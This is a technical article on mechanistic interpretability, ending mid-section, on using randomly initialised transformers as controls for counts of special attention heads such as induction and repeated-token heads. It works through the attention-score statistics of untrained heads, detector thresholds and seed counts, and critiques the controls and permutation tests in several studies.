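# Randomly initialised models as controls for claims about special attention heads, and how many seeds they need

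## What a head count claims and why it needs a comparison

Researchers who study the inside of language models often report a head count. They score every attention head in a trained model for some behaviour, such as finding an earlier copy of the current word, and count the heads that pass. They usually also claim that training produced those heads. One way to support that claim is to run the same procedure on a randomly initialised model, which has the same architecture but random, untrained weights. If the untrained model has no such heads, the argument goes, the behaviour cannot be a by-product of the architecture. *The Anxiety of Influence* (Balogh, 2026), a study of heads that detect whether a token has already appeared, gives this control one sentence.

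### Tokens, layers and attention heads

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding table turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). Each layer of the network takes these vectors as input and adds its results to them, and the running sum at each position is called the residual stream. Each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. A head determines how much every token draws on earlier tokens and what it copies from them. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is still a standard test subject, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024.

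A head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned weight matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value for that position. With the queries stacked into a matrix Q and the keys into K, the head's attention pattern is

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_head + M)

The product QKᵀ holds one number for every pair of positions, which is large when the query at one position lines up with the key at the other. Dividing by the square root of d_head, the length of the query and key vectors (64 in GPT-2 small), keeps these numbers in a workable range. The causal mask M adds minus infinity wherever a position would attend to a later one, and zero elsewhere. Softmax then turns each row into shares that add up to one, positive for the unmasked positions and exactly zero for the masked ones. A[t, j] is the share of its attention that position t gives to position j. Because the shares always add up to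 one, even a useless head must attend to some position.

A head's output at a position is the average of the value vectors, weighted by the head's attention to each token, multiplied by an output matrix. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) divide a head's weights into two circuits. The query and key weights (the QK circuit) determine where the head takes information from, and the value and output weights (the OV circuit) determine what it passes on. Measuring attention covers only the QK circuit, so a head that attends to exactly the right token may still pass on nothing useful.

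### How a detector finds an induction head

The best-known special head is the induction head. If a text contains token A followed by token B, and A appears again later, an induction head makes the model more likely to continue with B. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it favours "sat". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by two properties. The first is prefix matching, which means that the head attends from the second A to the token that followed the first A. The second is copying, which means that the head's output raises the logit (the model's raw score for a candidate next token) of the token it attends to.

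No head can do this alone, because its attention score for a pair of positions depends only on the vectors at those two positions, and B's embedding contains no information about what came before B. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual two-layer circuit. A previous-token head in an earlier layer writes information about the preceding token into each position. The induction head then matches its query, made from the current token, against that information.

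Fedorchenko and Alumäe (2026), in *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models*, write the prefix-matching score out in full. They draw N = 50 tokens at random from the vocabulary, put a start token in front, and feed the list to the model twice in a row. The second copy of token number i sits at position N + i, and an induction head there should attend to position i + 1, the token that followed the first copy. The score averages the attention on those targets:

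PM = (1 / (N − 1)) × the sum of A[N + i, i + 1] for i from 1 to N − 1

They then average over 40 such sequences. A score of 1 means the head put all its attention on the right token every time. The tokens are random because, as Olsson and colleagues explain, a head could score well on ordinary text by attending to words that would plausibly come next even without repetition.

A threshold turns the scores into a count. Crosbie and Shutova found that about 3% of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B score 0.3 or more, with the highest scores reaching 0.98. The detection count at that threshold is therefore about 31. A threshold of 0.2 or 0.5 could give a different count for the same model. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that the scores form a continuum, but they see a clear subset of heads far above random chance. Because that claim compares the heads with chance, it requires measuring the scores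 that chance produces.

Scores with the same name can measure different things. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) also uses a "prefix matching score", but its version measures attention from the second A to the first A rather than to the B after it. A head that attends to identical tokens would do very well on that version and badly on the one above. Singh and colleagues subtract attention to the incorrect label from attention to the correct earlier label, so a head that attends evenly to both scores zero. A control run with one of these scores does not carry over to the others.

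### Thresholds, weights and rankings

The most common kind of detector is an attention score with a fixed threshold, such as the prefix-matching score with a cut-off at 0.3. Computing the score requires running the model on prompts, so the count depends on the prompts as well as the heads.

Other detectors use only the weights. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, multiply a head's value and output weights by the model's embedding and unembedding matrices. The result is a table with an entry for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary, showing how strongly the head promotes the second token when it attends to the first. To test for the relation "country to capital", they take pairs such as France and Paris and compute how often the capital is among the tokens the head promotes most (the top 10, for most relations and models). If this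 happens for at least 15% of the pairs, they count the head as implementing the relation. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) uses a copying score computed from eigenvalues of the weights, which is 1 for an ideal copying head. Quirks of the prompts can't affect these detectors, but the detectors also don't measure where the head attends.

Elhelo and Geva chose a 15% threshold after trying several and comparing against randomly initialised heads. This is a sensible use of random weights, but if researchers pick a threshold because random heads rarely pass it, a later control showing that random heads rarely pass it adds no further evidence.

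Unlike either of these, a ranking lets the experimenter fix the number of heads in advance, so the count carries no information about training. Fedorchenko and Alumäe sort the heads by prefix-matching score and treat the top 10 as induction heads, which is about 1.5% of the heads in one of their models, 1.2% in another and 5% in the third. Crosbie and Shutova likewise select the top 1% and 3%. Fedorchenko and Alumäe's rule would also return ten heads from an untrained model, however low their scores. This isn't a problem in either study, because both use the ranking only to pick heads for a further experiment. Comparing a ranking with random weights requires comparing the scores themselves. For example, *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) reports the highest score in each model and works out the typical scores at initialisation, where attention is almost uniform.

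### The logic of a null model

A null model lacks the property that researchers claim to have found but is otherwise comparable, so it shows what their method returns when that property is absent. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 neuroscience demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis picked out brain regions that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had run many statistical tests without correcting for their number. Head counts carry a similar risk, because in a search over 144 or 1,024 heads, some may score high by chance. The paper proposes running the same analysis on the same architecture with randomised weights.

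Work on other interpretability methods shows that results from trained networks alone can mislead in practice. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) covers sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into features that people can supposedly understand. On language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, networks with random weights scored closer to the trained ones than to a control meant to score at chance.

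For a head count, the randomly initialised model keeps the mask, the softmax, the number and width of the heads, the prompts, the scoring rule and the threshold, and lacks only the learning. This comparison can reveal when heads pass the threshold without having learned anything. Suppose a detector accepts any head with an attention of at least 0.05 on its target, and ten tokens are visible at that point in the prompt. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives each token 0.1 and passes. With 200 visible tokens, the same head gives each 0.005 and fails.

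If the untrained model yields many heads, the count from the trained model is much weaker evidence of learning. The trained heads may still do what the researchers say, but the detector cannot show it. If the untrained model yields few or no heads, that supports the claim that training produced them. How strongly it does so depends on whether the test could have found any heads in the untrained model. *BERTology Meets Biology* (2020), a study of attention in protein models, first used a randomly initialised model as its null and found no attention weights above its threshold. The researchers so replaced that null with one made by shuffling the trained model's own attention weights, which keeps the large values but destroys their arrangement. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls correcting for such artefacts a low bar, which seems right for head counts.

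Finding no heads in a randomly initialised model also doesn't prove that the heads detected in a trained model are induction heads. Olsson and colleagues found that their models with more than 16 layers contain a few heads that score well on prefix matching but negatively on copying, so by their own definition these are not induction heads. A detector that measures only attention would count them, and finding none in an untrained model would not reveal the error. Crosbie and Shutova say that their score is a proxy and that confirming a true induction head requires mechanistic verification. Every target in their formula lies exactly 49 positions back, so a head that always attended 49 positions back would score 1 without matching any tokens. Balogh first detected four heads, but a different control, on sequence length, later ruled one out.

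The control also doesn't show that the heads matter to the output. Singh and colleagues trained a two-layer model with eight heads in its second layer, all of which showed some induction-like attention. Removing any one of them barely changed accuracy, because the others compensated. Even removing the strongest lowered accuracy by only about 1%. When the researchers switched off all but one head, accuracy did follow that head's attention score. In *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, Basavaraj and Kumar (2026) studied a different statistic, the alignment between a head's output and its own value vector. They could measure it almost perfectly in three models, but its correlation with the change in the model's loss when they removed the aligned part was 0.46 in GPT-2 and about zero in Pythia-410M. Noise in Pythia's loss effect accounts for some of the gap, but a head property can clearly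 be real and stable and still be a poor guide to importance.

### Random heads inside a trained model

To test whether heads are important, researchers use a different control, randomly chosen heads. Crosbie and Shutova disabled the 1% of heads in Llama-3-8B with the highest prefix-matching scores, replacing each head's output with its average. For comparison, they disabled the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers. The task was to recognise four-letter sequences that repeat a pair of letters, with ten examples in the prompt. Accuracy fell from 91.3% to 59.7% when they disabled the top-scoring heads, and to 85.9% when they disabled the random ones.

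Those random heads come from the same trained model as the chosen heads. Comparing the two shows whether the chosen heads matter more, but provides no evidence on whether training produced the chosen heads. A randomly initialised model cannot show whether heads matter, because it cannot do the task and so has no accuracy that removing heads could reduce. Elhelo and Geva needed both controls. They used random weights to help set the threshold, then random head sets to show that the detected heads mattered. In one set of results, removing the "country to capital" heads reduced accuracy on that task from 0.97 to 0.00, while removing random heads left it at 0.95.

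Other nulls also come from the trained model itself. Basavaraj and Kumar compared each head's output with value vectors from earlier positions in the same text, and found that this background accounted for 48% to 63% of the alignment they had measured. They could not have obtained that figure from random weights, because it describes the geometry of the trained network.

### One untrained model is one draw

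An initialisation seed is the number that starts the random number generator and so, for given code, fixes a model's starting weights. A sentence such as "a randomly initialised model contains no such heads" therefore describes one draw from a distribution of possible models, and the detection count varies across that distribution. If one untrained model in five contained a head that passed the detector, a researcher who tried a single seed would find none four times out of five. Testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small does not provide 144 independent trials, because the heads share one set of embeddings and later heads take the output of earlier ones as input.

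Many papers mention seeds, but the seeds often control something other than the language model's starting weights. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) averages its prefix-matching scores over four random seeds, which most likely means four draws of the random prompt, since the models had already finished training. Crosbie and Shutova's seeds choose the examples in the prompt and the random heads to disable. Fedorchenko and Alumäe use three seeds to train a small connector between an audio encoder and a language model whose weights stay fixed. Basavaraj and Kumar do vary the starting weights, over eight seeds, but they give every version of their model the same start within each seed. This largely removes from their comparison the variation due to starting weights, which is the quantity to measure when counting heads in untrained models.

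## What attention heads do before training

A detector finds heads in a randomly initialised model only if the random weights happen to make some head attend unevenly enough to pass. How uneven untrained attention gets depends on the width of the network and the spread of its starting weights, and for most detectors a short calculation can show whether untrained heads will pass. The figures for individual heads below come from such calculations, not from published measurements. They assume independent starting weights with mean zero, no bias terms, and a normalisation step before each attention layer, as in GPT-2.

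### How far attention scores spread

Layer normalisation rescales the vector at each position so that the squares of its d entries average 1, which gives the vector a squared length of d. Let s be the standard deviation of the entries in the query and key matrices. Each entry of a query is then a sum of d random terms and has variance d × s², and so does each entry of a key. The product of the two has variance (d × s²)². A raw attention score adds up d_head of these products, so its standard deviation is √d_head × d × s². The attention formula divides by √d_head, which leaves

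standard deviation of a score ≈ d × s²

The standard deviation of the scores does not depend on the number of heads or their width. GPT-2 small has d = 768, and the value usually given for s in GPT-2 is 0.02, so its scores have a standard deviation of about 0.31. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an untrained GPT-2-style model, the numbers entering the activation function have a standard deviation of about 0.55. This supports the value of 0.02, because a width of 768 and s = 0.02 would give √768 × 0.02 = 0.554.

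Scores this close together produce nearly even attention. If t tokens are visible, an even share is 1/t. A token whose score is one standard deviation above the average gets about 1.3/t, and one whose score is one standard deviation below gets about 0.7/t.

Random weights from another library can produce a different spread of attention scores. TransformerLens, which many interpretability researchers use, reportedly initialises weights with a standard deviation of 0.8/√d. For GPT-2 small that is 0.029 instead of 0.02, and because s is squared in the formula, the spread of the scores doubles to 0.64. Xavier initialisation, another common scheme, gives a square d × d matrix a standard deviation of 1/√d, which produces scores with a standard deviation of 1. Rules that scale with 1/√d produce the same spread at every width, while a fixed s of 0.02 produces a larger spread in wider models, reaching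 1.64 at Llama-3-8B's width of 4,096. Defaults also change between versions, so anyone who runs this control should compute and report the standard deviation of a query matrix in the newly created model.

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, argues that under standard schemes the scores shrink to zero as heads get wider, which would make untrained attention exactly even in a large enough model. But the scores don't shrink if the inputs are layer-normalised, because with s = c/√d their spread is c² at any width. A weaker claim does hold. If the vectors at the t visible positions are equally long and equally similar to one another, each position gets an average of 1/t of an untrained head's attention across seeds, however widely the scores vary.

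### The prefix-matching score of an untrained head

An untrained head gives its target an average attention share of 1/t at position t, which is enough to predict its score on the standard induction test. The test usually repeats a block of 50 random tokens, so the predicted score is the mean of 1/t over positions 51 to 100, or 0.0138. Adding a start token barely changes this. A threshold of 0.4 is 29 times as high, and the 0.3 used by Crosbie and Shutova is 22 times as high.

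Individual heads deviate only slightly from this average, because each head's score is the mean of 50 nearly independent shares of attention. The table gives approximate values for one sequence. Averaging over many sequences further narrows the spread in the last column.

| Starting weights | Standard deviation of scores | Attention to a token two standard deviations above average, as a multiple of an even share | Typical deviation of one head's prefix-matching score from 0.014 |
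|---|---|---|---|
| Width 768, s = 0.02 | 0.31 | 1.8 | 0.0006 |
| Width 768, s = 0.8/√d | 0.64 | 2.9 | 0.0014 |
| Any width, s = 1/√d | 1.00 | 4.5 | 0.003 |
| Width 4,096, s = 0.02 | 1.64 | 6.9 | 0.007 |

With the first set of weights, the highest-scoring of GPT-2 small's 144 heads would still score below 0.016. With the last set, a head would need to be about 40 standard deviations above the average to reach 0.3. Heads in later layers should score no higher than those in the first layer, because an untrained model has no previous-token head for them to build on. Untrained heads copy a blend of all earlier tokens. The preceding token makes up about 1/t of that blend at position t, and random query and key matrices have no tendency to match even that small share.

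The margin between untrained heads and the threshold almost disappears when few tokens are visible. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small GPT-2 models with contexts as short as 4 tokens, which forced them to shrink the repeated block to 2 tokens. Uniform attention then gives a prefix-matching score of (1/3 + 1/4)/2 = 0.29, so a large share of untrained heads would pass a threshold of 0.3.

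Aoyama and colleagues simulated random attention to set a threshold for chance. They drew the shares from a uniform Dirichlet distribution, under which every way of dividing attention among the visible tokens is equally likely. To count as above chance at the 1% level, attention had to reach 0.72 with a context of 4 tokens, 0.35 with 8 and 0.16 with 16. The scores of the models trained on those contexts stayed roughly flat throughout training, and the researchers concluded that these models had not formed induction heads.

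This simulation takes less compute than running a randomly initialised model, but the two can differ a good deal. Softmax produces uniform Dirichlet shares when the scores are independent and follow a particular skewed distribution with a standard deviation of 1.28. That is about four times the spread of scores in an untrained GPT-2 small, so the simulated thresholds are stricter than that model would require. At a width of 4,096 with s = 0.02, untrained attention varies more than the simulation does, so the thresholds would be too lenient. For a 50-token block, the simulated threshold would be just under 0.02.

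### Repeated tokens and fixed positions

Some detectors look for a consistent preference, however small, rather than a high share of attention. For these detectors, the relevant quantity is the part of a head's score that remains after averaging over many prompts.

In GPT-2's first layer, the vector at each position is the sum of a token vector and a position vector. If both start with the same spread, each supplies half the squared length after normalisation. The score for a pair of positions is the sum of four parts: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each part then has a standard deviation of about 0.15, and their sum has the standard deviation of 0.31 found above.

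Averaged over the vocabulary, a typical untrained head gives a token that matches the current one about 0.6% more or less attention than one that doesn't. The query and key matrices combine into a d × d matrix W = W_Q W_Kᵀ / √d_head, whose entries have standard deviation s², and the score for a pair of positions is xᵢᵀ W xⱼ. When the same token stands at both positions, averaging over the vocabulary cancels the off-diagonal entries of W and leaves half the sum of the diagonal ones, because token vectors supply half the squared length. The full sum has a standard deviation of √d × s² = 0.011, so a repeated token's average score is typically about 0.006 higher or lower, which changes its attention by 0.6%.

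Preferences for particular positions are much larger. The position-with-position part of the score is the same number in every prompt, because the position vectors don't change. At 0.15, it gives one position about 17% more attention than an even share. If the prompts share a template that also fixes the words at both positions, the entire 0.31 is the same in all of them. (If position vectors start with half the spread of token vectors, the two preferences become 0.009 and 0.06, which narrows the gap but leaves it wide.)

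This can mislead a researcher who looks for heads that respond to repeated tokens, as Balogh did. Suppose the repeated token is at the same place in 100 prompts of random tokens, and the researcher tests whether each head's score is higher for that place than for another fixed place. In an untrained head, the consistent difference between the two places is typically 0.22. The difference varies from prompt to prompt by about 0.38, so its average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 0.038. About 37% of untrained heads would pass a one-sided test at the 2.5% level, or roughly 53 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small. These heads do favour the place, but for reasons unrelated to repetition.

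Varying the repeated token's position between prompts removes the problem. The researcher would then need about 25,000 prompts for the typical preference of 0.006 to be two standard errors from zero.

### Position bias without training

Uniform attention in every head still produces a strong position bias in a model with several layers, because the causal mask gives early tokens more routes to later positions. In an example with three tokens and no residual stream, the first position holds only the first token after one layer, the second holds equal parts of the first two, and the last holds equal parts of all three. The second layer averages these mixtures at the last position, whose content is then 61% first token, 28% second and 11% third.

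Chowdhury generalises this to long texts. If x is a token's place in the text, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, its influence on the last position after H layers is

(ln(1/x))^(H−1) / (H−1)!

For H = 1, influence is the same at every position. For two or more layers, it grows without limit towards the start of the text. Residual connections also raise the influence of the last token. If each layer keeps a fraction 1 − α of a position's own vector and takes the rest from attention, a share of (1 − α)^H reaches the output without leaving the last position. Influence is therefore high at the start and at the last token, and low in between.

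Chowdhury tested this on a randomly initialised 24-layer Qwen2-0.5B. He measured how strongly the output at the last of 2,048 positions responds to small changes in each input embedding. The measured curve had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the predicted one, and the highest influence was about 100 times the lowest. Untrained GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium produced curves of the same shape. Switching off Qwen2's rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, made almost no difference.

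The comparison with the pretrained Qwen2 shows how a random-weight control can separate the effects of training from what is present at initialisation. The overall shape of the influence curve was present in both models, and the ratio of highest to lowest influence was about 1,000 after pretraining. When Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents, the pretrained model also showed sharp spikes of influence where one excerpt ended and the next began. The untrained model showed none, so training produced the spikes. In a separate run from fresh weights, sharp spikes appeared within about 50 training steps.

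These measurements track influence through the whole network, so they don't show that any single head favours the first token. They are relevant to methods that trace influence across layers, such as gradient attribution. Chowdhury also argues that the curve varies less between seeds when there are more heads, because their independent contributions average out. That is plausible for the total, but a head detector looks for individual heads that stand out, and averaging doesn't prevent a single head from standing out by chance.

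Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, agree that the mask favours early tokens and residual connections favour late ones, but they dispute how influence varies with position. They point out that with even attention and a constant α, influence falls steadily from the first token and then jumps at the last position, so tokens that are near the end but not last gain nothing. For a text of fixed length, the jump also vanishes as layers are added, because (1 − α)^H goes to zero. They seem to be right about this, so a general preference for recent tokens, as opposed to the last one, needs another explanation.

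One such explanation is a position scheme called ALiBi, which subtracts m × (i − j) from the score between positions i and j. The slope m is fixed in advance for each head, so the preference for recent tokens exists before training and is the same on every seed. If the rest of the score is close to zero, a head with m = 0.5 gives 39% of its attention to the current token and 24% to the previous one, however long the text, so it looks like a weak previous-token head. The previous token's share can't exceed 25% for any slope, except in very short texts or through chance variation in the scores.

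Herasimchyk and colleagues experimented on pretrained models, but one of their experiments comes close to describing untrained ALiBi heads. They removed the part of the attention scores that depends on content and kept only the mask and the slopes. They combined these with the strength of the residual connections, measured in the trained models, and predicted the influence of each position in Falcon-RW-7B with an error of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the residual connections, the error was 0.66.

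### Preferences that depend on the seed

The mask, the residual stream and ALiBi act in the same direction on every seed, but Li and colleagues also found strong preferences for particular next tokens that differ between seeds. They gave untrained models 10,000 sequences of random tokens and recorded which next token each model ranked highest. In a GPT-2-style model with 1.2 billion parameters and sequences of 1,024 tokens, token 23,062 ranked highest for 6.35% of the sequences with one seed, and token 20,694 for 10.20% with another. An even spread over the vocabulary of about 50,000 would give each token 0.002%. The embeddings were identical across seeds, so the difference came from the layers. The effect was much weaker in a small LLaMA-2-style model, where the most common prediction accounted for only 0.06% to 0.09% of the total.

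The cause lies mostly in the MLPs, the small networks in each layer that process every position separately, rather than in the attention heads. An MLP's activation function passes positive numbers through and suppresses most negative ones, so its output doesn't average out to zero. The random weights turn this imbalance into a shift in one direction, which depends on the seed but is much the same for every input. As a result, representations of unrelated texts become similar. Li and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.46 between the final representations of different random sequences in a 12-layer model. The similarity was 0.25 with only the MLPs and close to zero with only attention.

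Attention amplifies the effect because averaging cancels the differences between tokens and preserves what they share. In a simplified network without residual connections or normalisation, one MLP raised the similarity to 0.31. A second MLP raised it to 0.49, while averaging over 128 tokens raised it to 0.98.

When the vectors at all positions have a cosine similarity of ρ, their attention scores share a common component, which softmax cancels. The remaining spread of scores is d × s² × √(1 − ρ), where d is the model's width and s is the standard deviation of its initial weights. For GPT-2 small's width, a ρ of 0.46 reduces the spread from 0.31 to 0.23, so heads in later layers attend even more evenly than those in the first.

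The shared direction also makes a head's remaining preferences more consistent across prompts. In a model with RoPE, the shared parts of the query and key produce a score that depends only on the seed and the distance between two positions. Chowdhury shows that RoPE favours no distance on average over random weights, but a single draw can still favour some distances. At ρ = 0.46, this preference would be at most about 0.14. All targets in the prefix-matching test lie 49 positions back, so averaging over positions doesn't remove the preference. It could raise a head's score from 0.014 to about 0.016, still far below any threshold in use.

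Li and colleagues also found that the first token's attention output is unusually large before training. A head that attends evenly outputs the average of t value vectors at position t, and the variance of that average falls as 1/t. At position 100, the output is typically a tenth as large as at position 1. They connect this imbalance to attention sinks, which are heads that come to give a large share of their attention to the first token during training, regardless of what that token is. When they trained a small LLaMA-2-style model with its attention outputs rescaled to remove the imbalance, one version of the rescaling left almost no sinks.

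### Which detectors can find heads in an untrained model

If a fixed attention threshold lies far above an even share for the prompts used, no random head will pass it on any seed. For a prefix-matching threshold of 0.3 on 50-token blocks, this is so predictable that running the control mainly checks the code. Detectors that look for specific token pairs in the weights are just as unlikely to flag a random head. Under Elhelo and Geva's rule, a random head has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of placing a given capital among its top 10 tokens in a vocabulary of GPT-2's size. With 20 country–capital pairs, it would need three such hits to be flagged, which has a probability of about 1 in 100 million.

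Short prompts can reverse the result at the same threshold. A head that attends evenly gives the previous token an average of 4% of its attention over a 100-token prompt and 21% over a 10-token prompt. Li and colleagues count a head as a sink if the first token receives more than 25% of its attention, averaged over all positions. Even attention gives the first token 13% in their shortest texts, which have 32 tokens, but more than 25% in prompts of 12 tokens or fewer, where nearly every head in an untrained GPT-2 small would count as a sink. Similarly, with ALiBi, a previous-token detector with a threshold of 0.2 would accept heads with suitable slopes at any prompt length and on almost any seed.

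Detectors that require only a positive score are also unreliable. The eigenvalue copying score, for example, is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute values. In an untrained head it is close to zero, with a standard deviation of about 1.5/d_head, or 0.02 in GPT-2 small. A threshold of 0.5 would reject every untrained head, but a threshold of zero would accept half of them.

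The results depend most on the seed when the detector compares heads with one another. For example, a detector might accept any head that scores more than three standard deviations above the model's average. If untrained scores follow a normal distribution and heads are roughly independent, a model with 144 heads has 0.19 such heads on average, and about 18% of seeds produce at least one. With 1,024 heads, the average is 1.4, and about three quarters of seeds produce at least one.

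## Published head counts on random weights

Two of the studies above ran a head detector on random weights and reported how many heads it found. Balogh found none in an untrained model. Elhelo and Geva found none in five models and five heads in a sixth. Earlier research on syntax compared the accuracy of trained and untrained heads instead of counting them.

### Heads that detect repeated tokens

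Balogh calls his heads Bloom filter heads, after a data structure that Burton Bloom published in 1970. A Bloom filter stores a set of items in a small array of bits. Looking up an item in the set always produces a match, but looking up one that isn't in the set sometimes does too. These false positives become more common as the array fills.

Balogh wrote 100 groups of three sentences. The first sentence in each group repeats a content word, as in "The doctor examined the patient and the doctor prescribed medicine". The second has the same structure but no repeated content word, and the third replaces the repeated word with a synonym such as "physician". He ran GPT-2 small on these sentences and accepted a head if it met three criteria:

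- Its selectivity is above 3. Selectivity is the mean attention from a repeated token to its first occurrence, divided by the mean attention from a non-repeated token to a random earlier position.
- Its miss rate is below 10%. A miss is a repeated token that gives its first occurrence less than 0.01 of its attention.
- Its mean attention from repeated tokens to their first occurrence is above 0.05.

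Four of the 144 heads passed. In their names, L3H0 stands for head 0 in layer 3, counting from zero.

| Head | Mean attention to the first occurrence | Mean attention to a random earlier position | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0H1 | 0.478 | 0.003 | 146 |
| L0H5 | 0.452 | 0.006 | 74 |
| L1H11 | 0.478 | 0.009 | 53 |
| L3H0 | 0.277 | 0.005 | 51 |

The next head had a selectivity of 2.7, so any threshold between 2.7 and 51 would have selected the same four.

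Balogh reports in one sentence that a randomly initialised model with the same architecture has no Bloom filter heads, and concludes that training must have produced them. He doesn't give the number of models he tried, the initialisation scheme or any scores from untrained heads. In the paper's checklist, he lists 42 as the random seed for all stochastic operations, which suggests that he initialised only one random model. He also found 3 Bloom filter heads in GPT-2 medium, 27 in GPT-2 large and 4 in Pythia-160M, but he reports no untrained counts for those architectures. He also reports no untrained counts for previous-token heads or induction heads, of which he found 11 and 16 in GPT-2 small.

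### How untrained heads would score on the three criteria

In short sentences, untrained heads pass two of the three criteria almost automatically. The second "doctor" in the example is the eighth word, so if every word is one token, a head that attends evenly gives the first "doctor" 1/8, or 0.125, of its attention. This is well above both thresholds, 0.05 and 0.01. Untrained attention isn't perfectly even, but for the share to fall below 0.01, the score for the first "doctor" would have to be about 2.5 lower than the others, which is about four standard deviations with TransformerLens's default initialisation and eight with GPT-2's own.

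The result therefore depends on selectivity, which is about 1 for a head that attends evenly. To reach 3, a head has to favour the first occurrence consistently across the 100 sentences. Untrained heads have almost no consistent preference for matching tokens, but they do prefer particular positions. If every sentence puts the repeated word in the same two places, these preferences don't average out. In that case, with eight tokens visible, the score for the first place would have to be about 1.4 higher than the rest. Position preferences have a standard deviation of about 0.32 with TransformerLens's default weights, so about one untrained GPT-2 small in 2,000 would contain a head that reaches 3. With GPT-2's own spread, the chance is practically zero.

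Balogh was therefore almost certain to find no heads with any seed. His conclusion that training produced the behaviour is probably right, but his control adds little to what the architecture already implies.

The highest selectivity in the untrained model would have been more informative than the count, because the count above a threshold of 3 is zero whether the best untrained head scores 1.1 or 2.9. Under the same assumptions, about 10 of the 144 untrained heads would exceed a selectivity of 1.5 with TransformerLens's default weights.

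L0H1 also shows why trained heads score so far above untrained ones. It gives the first occurrence about four times an even share of attention and a random earlier token about a fortieth of an even share. Most of its selectivity of 146 therefore comes from giving the other tokens very little attention, which an untrained head with nearly even attention cannot do.

Balogh also tested the four heads on 761 passages of up to 256 tokens from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and found selectivities of 15 to 54. An untrained head that passes the attention and miss-rate criteria on ten-word sentences would fail both on most of a long passage. Once more than 100 tokens are visible, an even share of attention is below 0.01, so the head would miss most repetitions.

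### Testing the top four against random groups

Balogh supports his claim about the four heads with a permutation test. He drew 10,000 random groups of four heads from the trained model, and none had a mean selectivity as high as that of the four candidates, which gives p < 10⁻⁴. But the candidates are the four highest-ranked heads, so no other group of four can match their mean. There are about 17.2 million ways to choose four heads from 144, so the chance of drawing the top four even once in 10,000 attempts is about 0.06%.

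The top four heads of an untrained model would pass this test just as easily. The same problem affects his second test, which compares the ranks of the four candidates with those of the other heads and gives p < 10⁻⁷. There are 17.2 million ways to choose four heads from 144, so an exact rank test gives p = 5.8 × 10⁻⁸ for the top four of any 144 heads. His effect size of more than 12 standard deviations is still informative, because it depends on the size of the gap. A fairer test would compare the trained model's top four heads with the top four from each of many untrained models.

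### The candidate that a length control removed

L3H0 passed all three criteria, and the untrained model contained no head like it, but Balogh later removed it from the list. In an earlier version of the study, he had measured how often each head responds to a new token as though it had appeared before. For a Bloom filter, this false positive rate follows

p ≈ (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

where n is the number of stored items, m the number of bits, and k the number of hash functions, each of which assigns an item to one of the bits. L3H0 fitted the formula closely, with an R² of 0.99. However, Balogh had increased the length of the text along with the number of distinct tokens.

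When he fixed the length at 200 tokens and varied only the number of distinct tokens, from 5 to 180, L3H0's false positive rate was 100% at every setting. He got the same result with three ordinary heads and concluded that L3H0 attends to earlier text in general. A randomly initialised model could not have revealed the mistake, because training produced L3H0's behaviour, whichever description of it is correct.

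It is still unclear what L3H0 does, and his new description doesn't fit all of the evidence. A head that attended broadly to all earlier tokens would have a selectivity of about 1, but L3H0's is 51, and it gives a random earlier token only 0.005 of its attention. It may instead attend to the first token when nothing matches, as attention sinks do. That would explain why the ordinary heads also scored 100%, if the first token counts as part of the earlier text. L3H0 ranks only 50th of 144 on a standard test for heads that attend to duplicate tokens, while the other three candidates rank first, second and fourth.

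An untrained model would have been more useful in this capacity test, but Balogh doesn't report one there. In a related analysis, he counts a false positive when a head gives more than 0.1 of its total attention to the prefix (the block of earlier tokens). Suppose the capacity test uses the same rule and puts padding tokens between the prefix and the new tokens. A head that attends evenly would then give about 0.025 of its attention to a prefix of 5 tokens and about 0.25 to a prefix of 50. Its false positive rate would rise from near zero at 5 tokens to 100% by 50 and stay there, even though the head detects no repetition. If the padding comes last, the rate would be 100% at every prefix length, as it was for the ordinary heads.

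This matters for L1H11, which Balogh presents as a classic Bloom filter with a capacity of about 5 bits. Its false positive rate rises from 62.7% with 5 distinct tokens to 97.3% with 20 and 100% with 50 or more. The Bloom filter formula fits these results with an R² of 1.0, but it has two adjustable parameters, and three of the five data points are 100%. Running untrained heads through the same test would show how much of the curve comes from the layout of the prompt. The results for L0H1 and L0H5 are harder to explain by prompt layout, since their false positive rates stay at or below 4% even with 180 distinct tokens.

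### Random matrices in place of trained heads

Elhelo and Geva's detector, MAPS, doesn't run the model on text, so their control didn't need a complete untrained model. They worried that the detector might pick up similarities between token embeddings instead of something the heads had learned. To test this, they kept the trained embeddings and replaced each head's combined value and output matrix with random numbers. They drew the numbers from a normal distribution with the average mean and standard deviation of the trained matrices in the same layer. They then tested the random matrices for the same relations as the trained heads, such as "country to capital" or "verb to past tense".

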